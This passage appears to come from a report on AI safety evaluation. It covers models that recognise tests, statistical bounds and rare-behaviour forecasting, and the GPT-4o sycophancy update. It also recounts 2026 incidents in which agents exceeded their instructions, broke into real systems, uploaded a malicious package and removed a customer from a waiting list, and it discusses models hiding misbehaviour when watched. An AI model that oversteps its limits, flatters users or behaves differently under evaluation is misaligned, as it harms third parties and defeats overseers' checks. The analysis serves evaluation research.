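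Realistic tests have therefore become dangerous in themselves, and evaluators have responded by restricting them. AISI is adding finer network controls and real-time monitoring to its ranges. Ryan reports that Anthropic temporarily stopped many of its evaluations with internet access after incidents of its own. These precautions are sensible, but they widen the gap between tests and real use that live internet access had narrowed. If a model can reach only a short list of approved sites, evaluators can't see what it would do with the whole internet.

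### When a model recognises a test

Even a long and realistic test can give misleading results if the model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently as a result, which is called evaluation awareness. Clues can include an implausibly convenient password, a company with no history or a question that resembles a published benchmark. Training may have rewarded careful behaviour in situations that look like tests, so a model can behave differently in them without having any hidden plan.

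Recognising tests can greatly change a model's results. Suppose a model exceeds its instructions in 4% of real tasks but never does so when it recognises a test. If it recognises three-quarters of the tests, evaluators will observe a rate of 1%. If its successor has the same tendency but recognises 95% of the tests, the observed rate falls to 0.2%. The developer may then announce a fivefold improvement in alignment, although the model only became better at recognising tests.

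Nobody can yet estimate such numbers reliably for a real frontier model, but evaluators take the problem seriously. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol often reasoned about its evaluation environment. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argues that misalignment risk is low, but lists as one limitation of this argument that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

METR found Sol's open cheating somewhat reassuring because OpenAI had detected and reported it, which suggests that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, since the model might have learned to avoid detection. A conventional test before release can't show whether training has made a model better behaved or only better at hiding its misbehaviour. METR says evaluators would need deep access to a developer's internal systems to check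 this.

The same doubt applies to OpenAI's honeypot tests, in which Astra never went after the forbidden targets. That is a major improvement on Sol if Astra didn't recognise the honeypots, but much weaker evidence about how it behaves in real work if it did. The score is zero either way, so OpenAI would need other evidence to tell whether Astra recognised them. Replaying situations from real use, as OpenAI did with its long-running model, probably helps because such a test contains fewer invented details for a model to notice.

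Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. A model that believes it is in a fictional hacking exercise may attack targets it would leave alone if it thought they were real. AISI could not establish when its agents understood that they were acting on real people, and describes the evidence so far as mixed. If the agents thought the maintainer was part of the exercise, the incident is weaker evidence about their willingness to deceive people. It would still be worrying, because the maintainer was a real person.

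### When safeguards are off

Switching off a model's safeguards is the right way to find out what the model can do, but it overstates the risk from the product that customers get. AISI stresses that the configurations in its 122 runs are not commercially available and that there is no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. It would be wrong to conclude that any Claude subscriber could set off the same behaviour. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reported that the agents used internet access AISI had given them, rather than breaking out of its sandbox.

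The size of the overstatement depends on how well the safeguards work. Suppose a model completes an attack in 30% of attempts without safeguards, and the released version refuses 91.5% of disguised requests, the rate OpenAI reported for Astra. If refusals are unrelated to how hard the attack is, about 2.6% of attempts with the released version succeed. A government that used the 30% figure to decide whether to allow public release would be much too cautious.

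However, the 2.6% figure underestimates a determined attacker's success rate. Someone who finds a wording that the model accepts can reuse it and succeed 30% of the time until the company notices.

Tests run without safeguards can exaggerate the danger of selling a model, but their results may be close to accurate for internal deployment. Developers' own staff and trusted testers often use models with fewer restrictions and more access than customers have, and the July incidents all happened in such settings. AISI concluded that harm may come from capable agents that exceed their authority inside research organisations, as well as from people who misuse public products.

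## From a small sample of queries to mass use

Even a test with perfectly realistic queries covers only a tiny share of real use. A safety evaluation may contain a few thousand queries, while people send deployed models billions every day. A failure too rare to appear in the test can therefore happen thousands of times after release.

### What a clean result rules out

If a model fails at rate p and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n tests is (1 − p)^n. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because ln 0.05 is about −3. A developer who sees no failures can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. After 1,000 tests with no failures, the bound is 0.3%, which still allows up to 30,000 failures in ten million uses.

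The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the developer would need 30 million clean tests to bring the bound down to one expected failure in ten million uses. Whether a looser bound is good enough depends on the harm. A rate of 0.3% may be tolerable for clumsy advice, but not for usable instructions for a weapon.

The bound is too low if the tests overlap. Suppose 1,000 tests consist of 50 questions asked 20 times each. If failures depend mainly on the question, the developer has closer to 50 independent tests, and the bound is about 6%. Grader errors can also make the bound too low. If the grader recognises only half of the failures, the correct bound after 1,000 independent tests doubles to 0.6%. If the developer has used the same queries to find and fix failures, a clean result mostly shows that the fixes worked on those queries.

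### Whether test queries resemble real ones

The bound also applies only to queries like those in the test. Suppose 2% of real queries are of a kind missing from the test set, and the model fails on half of them. The overall failure rate is then at least 1%, or 100,000 failures in ten million uses, however many tests the model passes on other kinds of query.

Test sets can also exaggerate the failure rate, because developers often fill them with difficult or adversarial prompts. As with red-teaming, the results don't show how common a failure is in ordinary use.

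One remedy is to test on real queries. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company takes recent conversations, removes the old model's last answer, has the new model write a replacement, and counts the failures. OpenAI registered predictions in advance for 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4 and applied the method retrospectively to earlier GPT-5 models. Half of all predictions were within a factor of 1.5 of the rate OpenAI later measured in real use, although the worst errors could be roughly ten times as large.

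Replayed conversations are also harder for a model to recognise as tests. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of them as evaluations, compared with 5.4% for real traffic and almost 100% for traditional test sets.

OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages, though such a behaviour could still occur up to 50 times in ten million messages. Past conversations may also differ from future ones, since people may use a more capable model for new kinds of work. OpenAI found that imperfect simulation caused more of the method's error than changes in users' prompts did. But the data came from one series of models between August 2025 and March 2026, so a bigger change in use might matter more.

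In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested the method with a much wider gap between old and new conversations. They replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, with recent OpenAI models. For three GPT-5-series models, the predicted failure rates were within about a factor of three of the real ones on average. But the errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories most connected to agents' work, such as lying about tools, than for the rest. WildChat consists mostly of short chats, so an outside auditor could use it to estimate failures in ordinary conversations, but not reliably in agents' work.

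### Forecasting failures before they appear

Replaying conversations can measure a failure only if it occurs during the test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) presents a method for forecasting failures that have not yet appeared in any test. Like forecasts from small models to large ones, the method extrapolates beyond the data, but it does so to more queries of the same model.

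The method starts with each query's elicitation probability, p, which is the chance that the model shows the unwanted behaviour when it answers that query once. Testers can estimate p by sampling many answers. They can also calculate exactly how likely the model is to give one particular harmful answer, which takes much less computation. Two queries that have never produced a harmful answer may have p values of one in a million and one in a thousand, but a record of passes and failures would show both as passes.

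Jones and colleagues then convert each probability into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p).

A higher score means a riskier query. The statistical theory of extreme values suggests that the top of many distributions follows one of a few standard shapes. For the shape that Jones and colleagues assume, the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ, written S(ψ), falls along a nearly straight line at high scores:

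ln S(ψ) = aψ + b.

They fit a and b to the ten riskiest queries in the test. Among n queries in real use, the riskiest should be roughly a one-in-n query, so they set S to 1/n and solve for the score:

ψₙ = −(ln n + b)/a.

Converting this score back into a probability gives the forecast. Suppose that among 1,000 test queries, one in 100 has a p of at least one in a million, and the riskiest has a p of one in 10,000. For simplicity, the table is based on a line through just these two points.

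| Number of queries | Score of the riskiest | Its chance of eliciting the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | −2.63 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | −2.22 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −1.81 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −1.41 | 1 in 60 |

A tester who sampled one answer to each of the 1,000 queries would almost certainly see no failures, but the line predicts that 100,000 queries will include one that produces a failure about once in every 60 tries.

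Jones and colleagues use the same line to forecast how many queries will exceed a chosen probability of producing the behaviour, and the chance that at least one of n answers will show it. That chance can be high even if no single query is especially dangerous. If each of 100,000 queries had a one-in-100,000 chance of producing the behaviour, there would be a 63% chance that at least one did.

### How accurate the forecasts were

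Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, mainly with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. They also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, avoid shutdown, or move its weights or other important information elsewhere. For these questions, they varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. The forecasts covered up to about 1,000 times as many queries as the tests.

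For the dangerous topics, 72% of the forecasts for the riskiest query were within a factor of ten of the true probability. The share was 86% for forecasts that extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 (a factor of about 250) for a simpler baseline that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores. Many of the probabilities were so small that even a large relative error made no practical difference. More importantly for safety, the new method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline.

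For the multiple-choice questions, Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, reports an average error of 0.05 in forecasting the highest probability of a misaligned choice, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. This average includes questions on which the test had already produced misaligned choices. The method's advantage was much smaller on the remaining questions, where a developer would need a forecast, with errors of 0.14 for the method and 0.18 for the baseline. The method was far better at predicting how often a system prompt would lead to a misaligned choice, with an average error of about one order of magnitude, compared with four for the baseline.

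These experiments simulated deployments of at most 500,000 queries. Jones and colleagues think the method could extend to billions, but checking that before release would be too expensive.

### Changing users and determined attackers

The forecasts assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. This was true in the experiments because Jones and colleagues generated a large pool of queries and split it at random. They did not study attackers who adapt to the model's answers, or customers who start using a model for something new.

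In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tried the method on real prompts that WildChat had marked as toxic. They forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

The forecast can come out too low in two ways. The true curve may bend away from the straight line, so that risk rises faster than expected. Or real use may include a rare, dangerous kind of query that the test set lacks, so the line describes only the safer kinds. Jones and colleagues generated all their queries about a given substance from the same instruction, so those queries were probably more alike than real prompts are. This may be why their method did better on their own data.

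Forecasting mass use from a small sample is harder when the test queries are known to differ from real ones. Schwarzer and Niekum built a game in which a model has to keep a password secret. When they based their forecasts on only the mildest kind of attack and checked them against the other kinds, the squared error rose from 3.08 to 13.83.

Schwarzer and Niekum fine-tune the model until the forecast becomes accurate. In the password game, this cut the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60 and made the worst leaks far less likely. But a model can become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. In a version without safeguards against this, the forecast improved while the highest chance of a leak rose from about 11% to over 50%. The approach also requires large sets of training queries and has been tried only on models with up to 8 billion parameters, so it is not yet a solution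 for frontier developers.

Small changes in wording can matter as much as the kind of query. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a model reword harmful questions without trying to make them more likely to get harmful answers. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B rose from about one in eight million to 28% with the most effective of 25 rewordings. Once attackers reuse such a wording, the queries the model receives no longer resemble a random sample, and a forecast based on a random sample will be far too low.

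Angell and colleagues also found a way to estimate elicitation probabilities with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary repeated sampling. Jones and colleagues had mostly used the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which misses other ways of giving the same information. Angell's team instead modified the model to give harmful answers more often, sampled from the modified version, and weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to give it. But the method requires access to the model's weights, so most outside evaluators could not use it on a commercial model.

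The savings matter because a single answer to each query reveals little. Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of 313 harmful questions when asked each one once, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when asked each one 10,000 times.

Angell and colleagues found that their estimates predicted the worst risk well on unseen queries. Their test was easier than the one Jones's team used, because the unseen set was only a little over twice as large as the test set. They also split the reworded questions at random, so versions of the same question probably appeared in both sets.

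*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for estimating the probability of rare model behavior without access to the model's weights. The method draws prompts from a fixed distribution, keeps the worst cases, generates variations on them, and repeats. If each round keeps the worst tenth, the cases left after three rounds represent one prompt in a thousand. The researchers needed as few as 200 queries to estimate the probability of extremely long answers. But they constructed the prompts artificially, and the estimates varied substantially with the distribution they chose. They therefore present the results as a way to compare models under the same conditions, not as predictions of how often real users will see a failure.

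### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. This is one of OpenAI's best-documented testing failures, and better statistics would not have prevented it.

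The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy, and that the ratings probably favoured agreeable answers.

Before release, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run without real users, generally looked good. The company also gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test and compared their reactions with those of people who had the old one. The users with the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of its launch evaluations measured it.

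OpenAI had to choose between the positive test results and the testers' subjective doubts. It released the update because users had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call". The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early usage and feedback had made the problem clear. The company changed the system prompt that night to reduce the effect. On Monday it began returning users to the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

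A larger A/B test would probably not have helped. The trial involved real users with real queries, so the sample may well have been representative. But the test measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery. Training had rewarded the same kind of approval, so the test was likely to favour the flattery that training had introduced. A short trial also can't show how people feel about a flattering model after weeks of use. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the problem, OpenAI acknowledged that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

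Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust automated evaluations and A/B tests over the experts. That is easier to say in hindsight, because a feeling that something is slightly off is weak evidence, and OpenAI did not report in its accounts how many earlier updates had prompted similar doubts and turned out fine. The lack of a sycophancy test is harder to excuse, because OpenAI already knew about the risk and had discouraged sycophancy in its published guidelines for model behaviour.

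Afterwards, OpenAI began adding sycophancy evaluations to its launch process. It promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality traits as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was indirect or subjective and the A/B tests looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models before release and comment on them. Written comments can reveal a fault that nobody thought to measure, but they can delay a launch only if someone with the authority to do so reads them.

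## Incidents and field data as late evidence

Users noticed GPT-4o's sycophancy within days, although OpenAI's tests had missed it. Real use often exposes such faults, but only after the developer has decided to release the model. Incident counts are a lagging indicator because they rise only after something has gone wrong. The oil and chemical industries have long dealt with this problem, and a refinery explosion in 2005 showed that a low incident count can be badly misleading.

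### Injury rates at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City were restarting a unit after maintenance. They pumped flammable liquid into a 52-metre tower for over three hours without draining any. The level indicator showed the liquid falling while it was rising, and a backup alarm failed. The liquid overflowed, formed a cloud of vapour and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180.

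The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's investigation report, *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), traced the disaster partly to the way BP measured safety. Managers paid most attention to the rate of personal injuries, which was very low. That rate mostly reflects hazards such as falls. Process safety, the prevention of fires, explosions and chemical releases, depends more on the condition of pipes, valves and instruments, so a plant's injury rate can improve while its process safety gets worse. In July 2004, the refinery's managers reported their "best ever" injury rate to a visiting BP executive. A contractor had died in a fall there two months earlier, but the rate did not reflect this because the standard American injury rate excludes deaths.

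Other measures were getting worse. Between 2002 and 2004, leaks and other losses of containment rose from 399 to 607 a year. The share of process-safety tasks that staff completed fell from 95% to 79%, and the manager responsible said the decline began after BP stopped counting these tasks towards bonuses. A BP vice-president said that executives had considered intervening further at Texas City but did not because injury rates had improved. The federal workplace regulator was also prone to miss such problems, because it concentrated its inspections on sites with high injury rates.

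A separate panel led by former US secretary of state James Baker reached the same conclusion, finding that BP "mistakenly interpreted improving personal injury rates" as a sign of acceptable process safety, according to CBS News. The panel recommended that BP work with regulators, unions and the rest of the industry to agree on a set of leading and lagging indicators. The Chemical Safety Board later found the same focus on injury rates before the explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, according to EHS Today.

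Whether an indicator is leading or lagging depends on the harm in question. A leak is a lagging indicator of a corroded pipe, because the pipe has already failed, but a leading indicator of an explosion. The closest equivalent in AI is a near miss, in which a model exceeds its limits without doing serious damage. A developer that records only damage will miss any warning that near misses might give of worse incidents.

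### How long incidents stay hidden

In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each disclosed that their models had broken into outside organisations' systems during training or testing. The OpenAI model was supposed to use published statistics to research Australian spending on medicines for skin conditions. It failed to get non-public data from one health agency and then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed.

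Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI hacked three companies during cyber tests* (2026) gives the dates for Anthropic, and Anews' *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (2026) gives those for Google. Both companies had used test environments from the security firm Irregular that mistakenly had internet access.

| Case | Event | Developer learned of it | Public disclosure | Event to discovery | Discovery to disclosure |
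|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 24 September | At most 54 days | At least 43 days |
| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | 24 July | 30 July | 85 to 114 days for the earliest | 6 days |
| Google: three companies | May | End of July | 18 September | About 2 to 3 months | About 7 weeks |

The Medicare dates are in Australian time. The other two cases have ranges because the published accounts give only the month of the event.

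None of the three developers found the problem through routine monitoring. OpenAI and Anthropic searched their old records after the Hugging Face incident in July. Google learned of its case from Irregular, perhaps because Anthropic had alerted Irregular on 27 July. The cluster of disclosures between July and September therefore reflects when companies looked rather than when their models became more likely to break into systems. A count of public reports at the end of June would have included none of these cases, although at least one incident in each case had already happened.

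Even after an incident is discovered, the evidence can take weeks to reach everyone who needs it. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach and 29 days after its security team had documented it. OpenAI sent the email to an address meant for tips from the public, and the agency's security staff did not see it for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email.

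The first account also understated what had happened. In its email, OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but in its public statement of 28 September, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), it listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. OpenAI still found no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records. It apologised for its handling of the response in the same statement, which IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reproduced at length.

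OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, about three weeks after documenting the Medicare breach and a week before telling Services Australia about it. An agency deciding that week whether to adopt Astra could not have taken the breach into account. The incident involved a different, experimental model without the usual safeguards, so it would have been weak evidence about Astra. But it was relevant to how well OpenAI supervised its agents, which a customer might reasonably have wanted to know.

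### What real use can add

A test covers the situations its designers thought of. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber security agency, described the case of a user who asked an AI assistant to book gym classes. The assistant changed the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list, which the user had not explicitly approved and the assistant could not reverse. The assistant might well have passed a test of whether it could book a class, because the person who lost out was neither the user nor the tester.

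Real incidents can also show what a model does when its target is real, which a simulation can't show directly. Google said its model had ended each intrusion once it recognised that the systems belonged to real companies. Claude Opus 4.7 continued after finding evidence that it was on the open internet, while Anthropic's newest research model stopped. These cases are few and were described by the companies that made the models, so they can't support a ranking. They do show that developers need to check how a model responds when it discovers that its target is real.

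Large collections of records can also reveal events too rare for ordinary tests to catch. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. Six of them, or about one in 23,500, were involved in the three incidents, according to the company's post as quoted by Willison (2026). At that rate, a test of 1,000 runs would have a 96% chance of missing such events entirely, and a tester would need about 70,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The calculation is rough because it treats the runs as independent, although four of the six affected the same organisation. The rate also comes from cyber exercises without the usual safeguards, so it doesn't apply to customers' use.

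Finally, incidents test the people and systems around the model. In one of Anthropic's cases, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. Financial Express' *How Anthropic's Claude AI 'gained unauthorised access' to 3 organisations* reported that PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour. A test on an isolated network would not have measured how quickly PyPI responded or how far the package could spread before then.

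### When nobody reports harm

Developers and their customers may take a lack of reported harm as evidence that a model is safe. How strong that evidence is depends on how often people use the model, how likely they are to notice harm, and how likely they are to report it. Suppose that people use a model N times, that each use causes harm with probability p, that somebody notices a given harm and traces it to the model with probability d, and that whoever notices reports it with probability r. The expected number of reports is

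N × p × d × r.

If N uses produce no reports, the 3/n rule for clean tests gives an upper bound of 3/(Ndr), at 95% confidence, on p, the probability of harm per use. Here d is the fraction of harms that people notice, and r is the fraction of noticed harms that they report. After a million uses without a report, the bound is three harms per million uses if people notice and report every harm. If they notice half the harms and report a tenth of those, it rises to 60 per million. Nobody knows d or r very well, so the bound is uncertain.

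Exposure is low soon after a release, or when few people have access. Anthropic strictly limited the release of its first Mythos model, according to NDTV's *Anthropic AI Models Hacked 3 Organisations During Cybersecurity Tests*. A clean record among a small group of vetted customers is little evidence of what criminals would do with the same model. Exposure can also be too low to reveal a rare harm. If a refinery has a one-in-ten chance of a major explosion each year, it still has a 59% chance of going five years without one. The Texas City process safety manager warned in 2004 that such accidents were easy to ignore because they were infrequent.

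Detection was poor in all three cases in the table. Two of the organisations whose systems Claude had entered learned about it only when Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it published its findings. Anthropic acknowledged that it could have done more to review its network logs and transcripts. Services Australia had not noticed the Medicare breach either. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reported that the government's investigation would examine why its systems had failed to detect the breach. Harms that take two months to find will almost certainly be missing from the reports in a model's first month.

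Even people who know about an incident may have reasons not to report it. Google disclosed its case only after the Wall Street Journal asked about it. Until then, Google had been one of the few AI labs without a disclosed security lapse, according to *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026). In August, Google's public record would have looked better than Anthropic's, although Google's model had also broken into three companies.

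Google said the intrusions did not warrant disclosure because they had caused no harm. That is a fair argument about their severity, particularly if the model stopped each time, as Google said. But reporting only harmful incidents leaves out near misses, which might warn others in time to prevent harm. Jack Cable, who runs an AI security company, objected that models were exceeding their limits and carrying out real attacks, whatever the result.

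A company that searches thoroughly and publishes what it finds can also look more dangerous than one that doesn't search. Staff at Texas City were similarly discouraged from reporting. The site's 2005 business plan warned that it was "not reporting all incidents in fear of consequences". If each developer also published how many runs or conversations it reviewed and how it searched them, that would help readers judge whether a higher incident count reflects a better search or a worse model.

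### Staged release and withdrawal

Staged release lets a developer learn from real use while limiting the damage. The developer first decides what to monitor, how long the stage will last and which results would stop the release. It then gives the model to a small group, such as its own staff or vetted customers, and keeps the previous version running. Afterward, it reviews the records, contacts users and investigates near misses. If the results are acceptable, it gives more people access and repeats the process, because a larger group will use the model in new ways.

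Withdrawing a model also takes preparation, and someone must have the authority to order it at any hour. Once that person gives the order, the developer stops new sessions, halts running agents, returns users to the previous version, and cancels any passwords or access keys the agents hold. It then has to tell the people affected and repair what it can.

A developer can estimate how much harm a stage allows. If people use the model N times a day, each use causes harm with probability p, and detection and withdrawal together take D days, the expected number of harms before the withdrawal is complete is N × p × D. If one use in 100,000 causes harm, a developer with 10,000 uses a day and a delay of 54 days should expect about five harms. With ten million uses a day, the expected number rises to 5,400, or to 300 if the developer cuts the delay to three days.

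Small stages limit harm but also produce less evidence. At this rate, a two-week stage with 10,000 uses a day would have a 75% chance of containing at least one harm. If the developer takes 54 days to find it, the stage will end long before then, and having found no harm by its end would not be evidence that none occurred. A stage has to last long enough for the harm to occur and for somebody to notice it.

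Late evidence is most useful when the first harms are small, detection is quick and the developer can undo the release. The sycophantic version of GPT-4o came fairly close to meeting all three conditions, although some users may have acted on bad advice before OpenAI withdrew it. A model that could help somebody start an epidemic fails the first condition, because a single misuse could be catastrophic. Staged release alone can't make that risk acceptable, though vetting the first users may reduce it.

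The effects of a release can also remain after the developer withdraws it. PyPI removed Mythos 5's malicious package quickly, but 15 systems, including an automated security scanner, had already downloaded it. Withdrawing the gym assistant would not have put the other customer back on the waiting list. Developers can repair less by switching agents off when those agents can act more freely on outside systems.

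### Why published weights are different

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them and run the model on their own computers. The developer can't then cancel their access or halt their agents, and deleting the original download doesn't affect the copies. It can release a corrected version, but it can't make people install it, and those who want a dangerous ability the correction removes have a reason to keep the old one.

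Publishing weights also slows detection, because the developer has no record of what people do with their own copies. Outside researchers can study the model more freely and may find flaws the developer missed. Their findings help people defend themselves and help developers build the next model, but the developer can't withdraw the weights already published.

A developer can run a model on its own servers for several months before deciding whether to publish the weights. This is better than publishing immediately, because real use may reveal a reason not to. But those months provide evidence about a monitored product with its safeguards in place, and people who have the weights can remove the refusals and train the model further. The developer would therefore also need to test what determined users could make from the weights, and have the results before publishing. It might reasonably accept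 some uncertainty about a model with modest abilities, since the worst likely harm is limited, but if a model might enable a catastrophe, evidence that arrives after publication is too late to keep anyone from having it.

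## A late indicator in practice: how much AI speeds up AI research at Anthropic

A company's pace of progress is another lagging indicator. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy treats a doubling of that pace as a possible sign that AI is automating AI research. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the reason to watch the pace is that it determines how quickly the risks from advanced models increase. A faster pace also makes every other evaluation go out of date sooner.

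### Telling a faster pace from a single jump

Suppose a company's models normally gain 15 points a year on a capability index, and then it builds one that is 5 points better than expected. The pace may have doubled, or one good idea may have produced a single jump, after which the old pace will resume. The table compares the total gain under each explanation with the gain at the old pace.

| Months since the change | Old pace | Single jump of 5 points | Doubled pace |
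|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 10 (2.0 times) | 10 (2.0 times) |
| 8 | 10 | 15 (1.5 times) | 20 (2.0 times) |
| 12 | 15 | 20 (1.3 times) | 30 (2.0 times) |

The two explanations predict the same score after four months and scores 5 points apart after eight. Even that gap may be too small to tell them apart if each score is uncertain by a few points. Testing the current model more thoroughly doesn't help much, because the missing evidence is about models the company hasn't built yet. For the same reason, the company can't detect a lasting change of pace during a 14-day waiting period before a model's first use.

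A company that wants to know sooner has to look at causes, such as how much research work its models do. These can change before the pace of research does, but someone then has to estimate how much they affect it.

### From a staff survey to a factor of two

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development (R&D). It based this on the claim that Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work were saturated, meaning that models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to be informative. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the company therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

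In a review published on 8 May, METR found this evidence inadequate. It criticised the survey's size, framing and coarse answer options, and noted that Anthropic had counted one missing response as negative. The survey was so small that even if all 16 people had said no and were a random sample, up to 17% of Anthropic's researchers could have disagreed, at 95% confidence.

METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could automate research. I think this is the more serious problem, since a model that made every researcher twice as productive could still be unable to replace any of them.

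Judging by the Risk Report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of evidence that had appeared since the release of Opus 4.6, including its own evaluations and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key domain. That evidence is a sensible basis for a conclusion about Opus 4.6, but it wasn't available when Anthropic decided to release the model. The review also didn't cover Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that METR had already tested in March. METR asked Anthropic to improve its surveys and to report other evidence that could serve as more of a leading indicator.

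Such evidence was hard to find. In principle, the best way to measure a speed-up is a randomised trial in which developers do some tasks with AI and others without it. METR (2026) reported in February that its trial of this kind had become unreliable. Some developers had declined to take part or to include some of their work, presumably because they didn't want to do it without AI. The true speed-up was therefore probably larger than the trial measured.

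The amount of code staff produce is easier to count. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In July, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that this implied each researcher's output had more than doubled, assuming the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagreed. Even if he was right, doubling each researcher's output doesn't necessarily make the company's models improve twice as fast.

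Anthropic addressed acceleration in its next Risk Report, published on 14 August. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) noted that Claude by then wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into the company's production systems. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated R&D as low, but ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) found that the company was noticeably less confident in that rating than before, because the best task-based tests had saturated.

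The public version of the August report described AI as making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compared this with the private version that METR was allowed to read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97 times, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

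METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR was right. The public wording matched the central estimate, but no one could measure acceleration precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, and the public version left out Anthropic's admission that the true figure might be higher.

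The system card for Claude Opus 5.5 followed on 22 September. METR (2026) assessed for it whether using Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate AI R&D at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. METR had 10 business days of access and used five tasks, including a constrained version of a competition to train a small language model quickly. It described the evaluation as preliminary and did not try to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. According to the blogger thezvi, the system card's estimate was a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

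### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

By then METR was already working on a much deeper study. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, training metrics, staff numbers, internal surveys and records of what Anthropic spent on running AI agents. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. It did not pay METR, but gave it free tokens.

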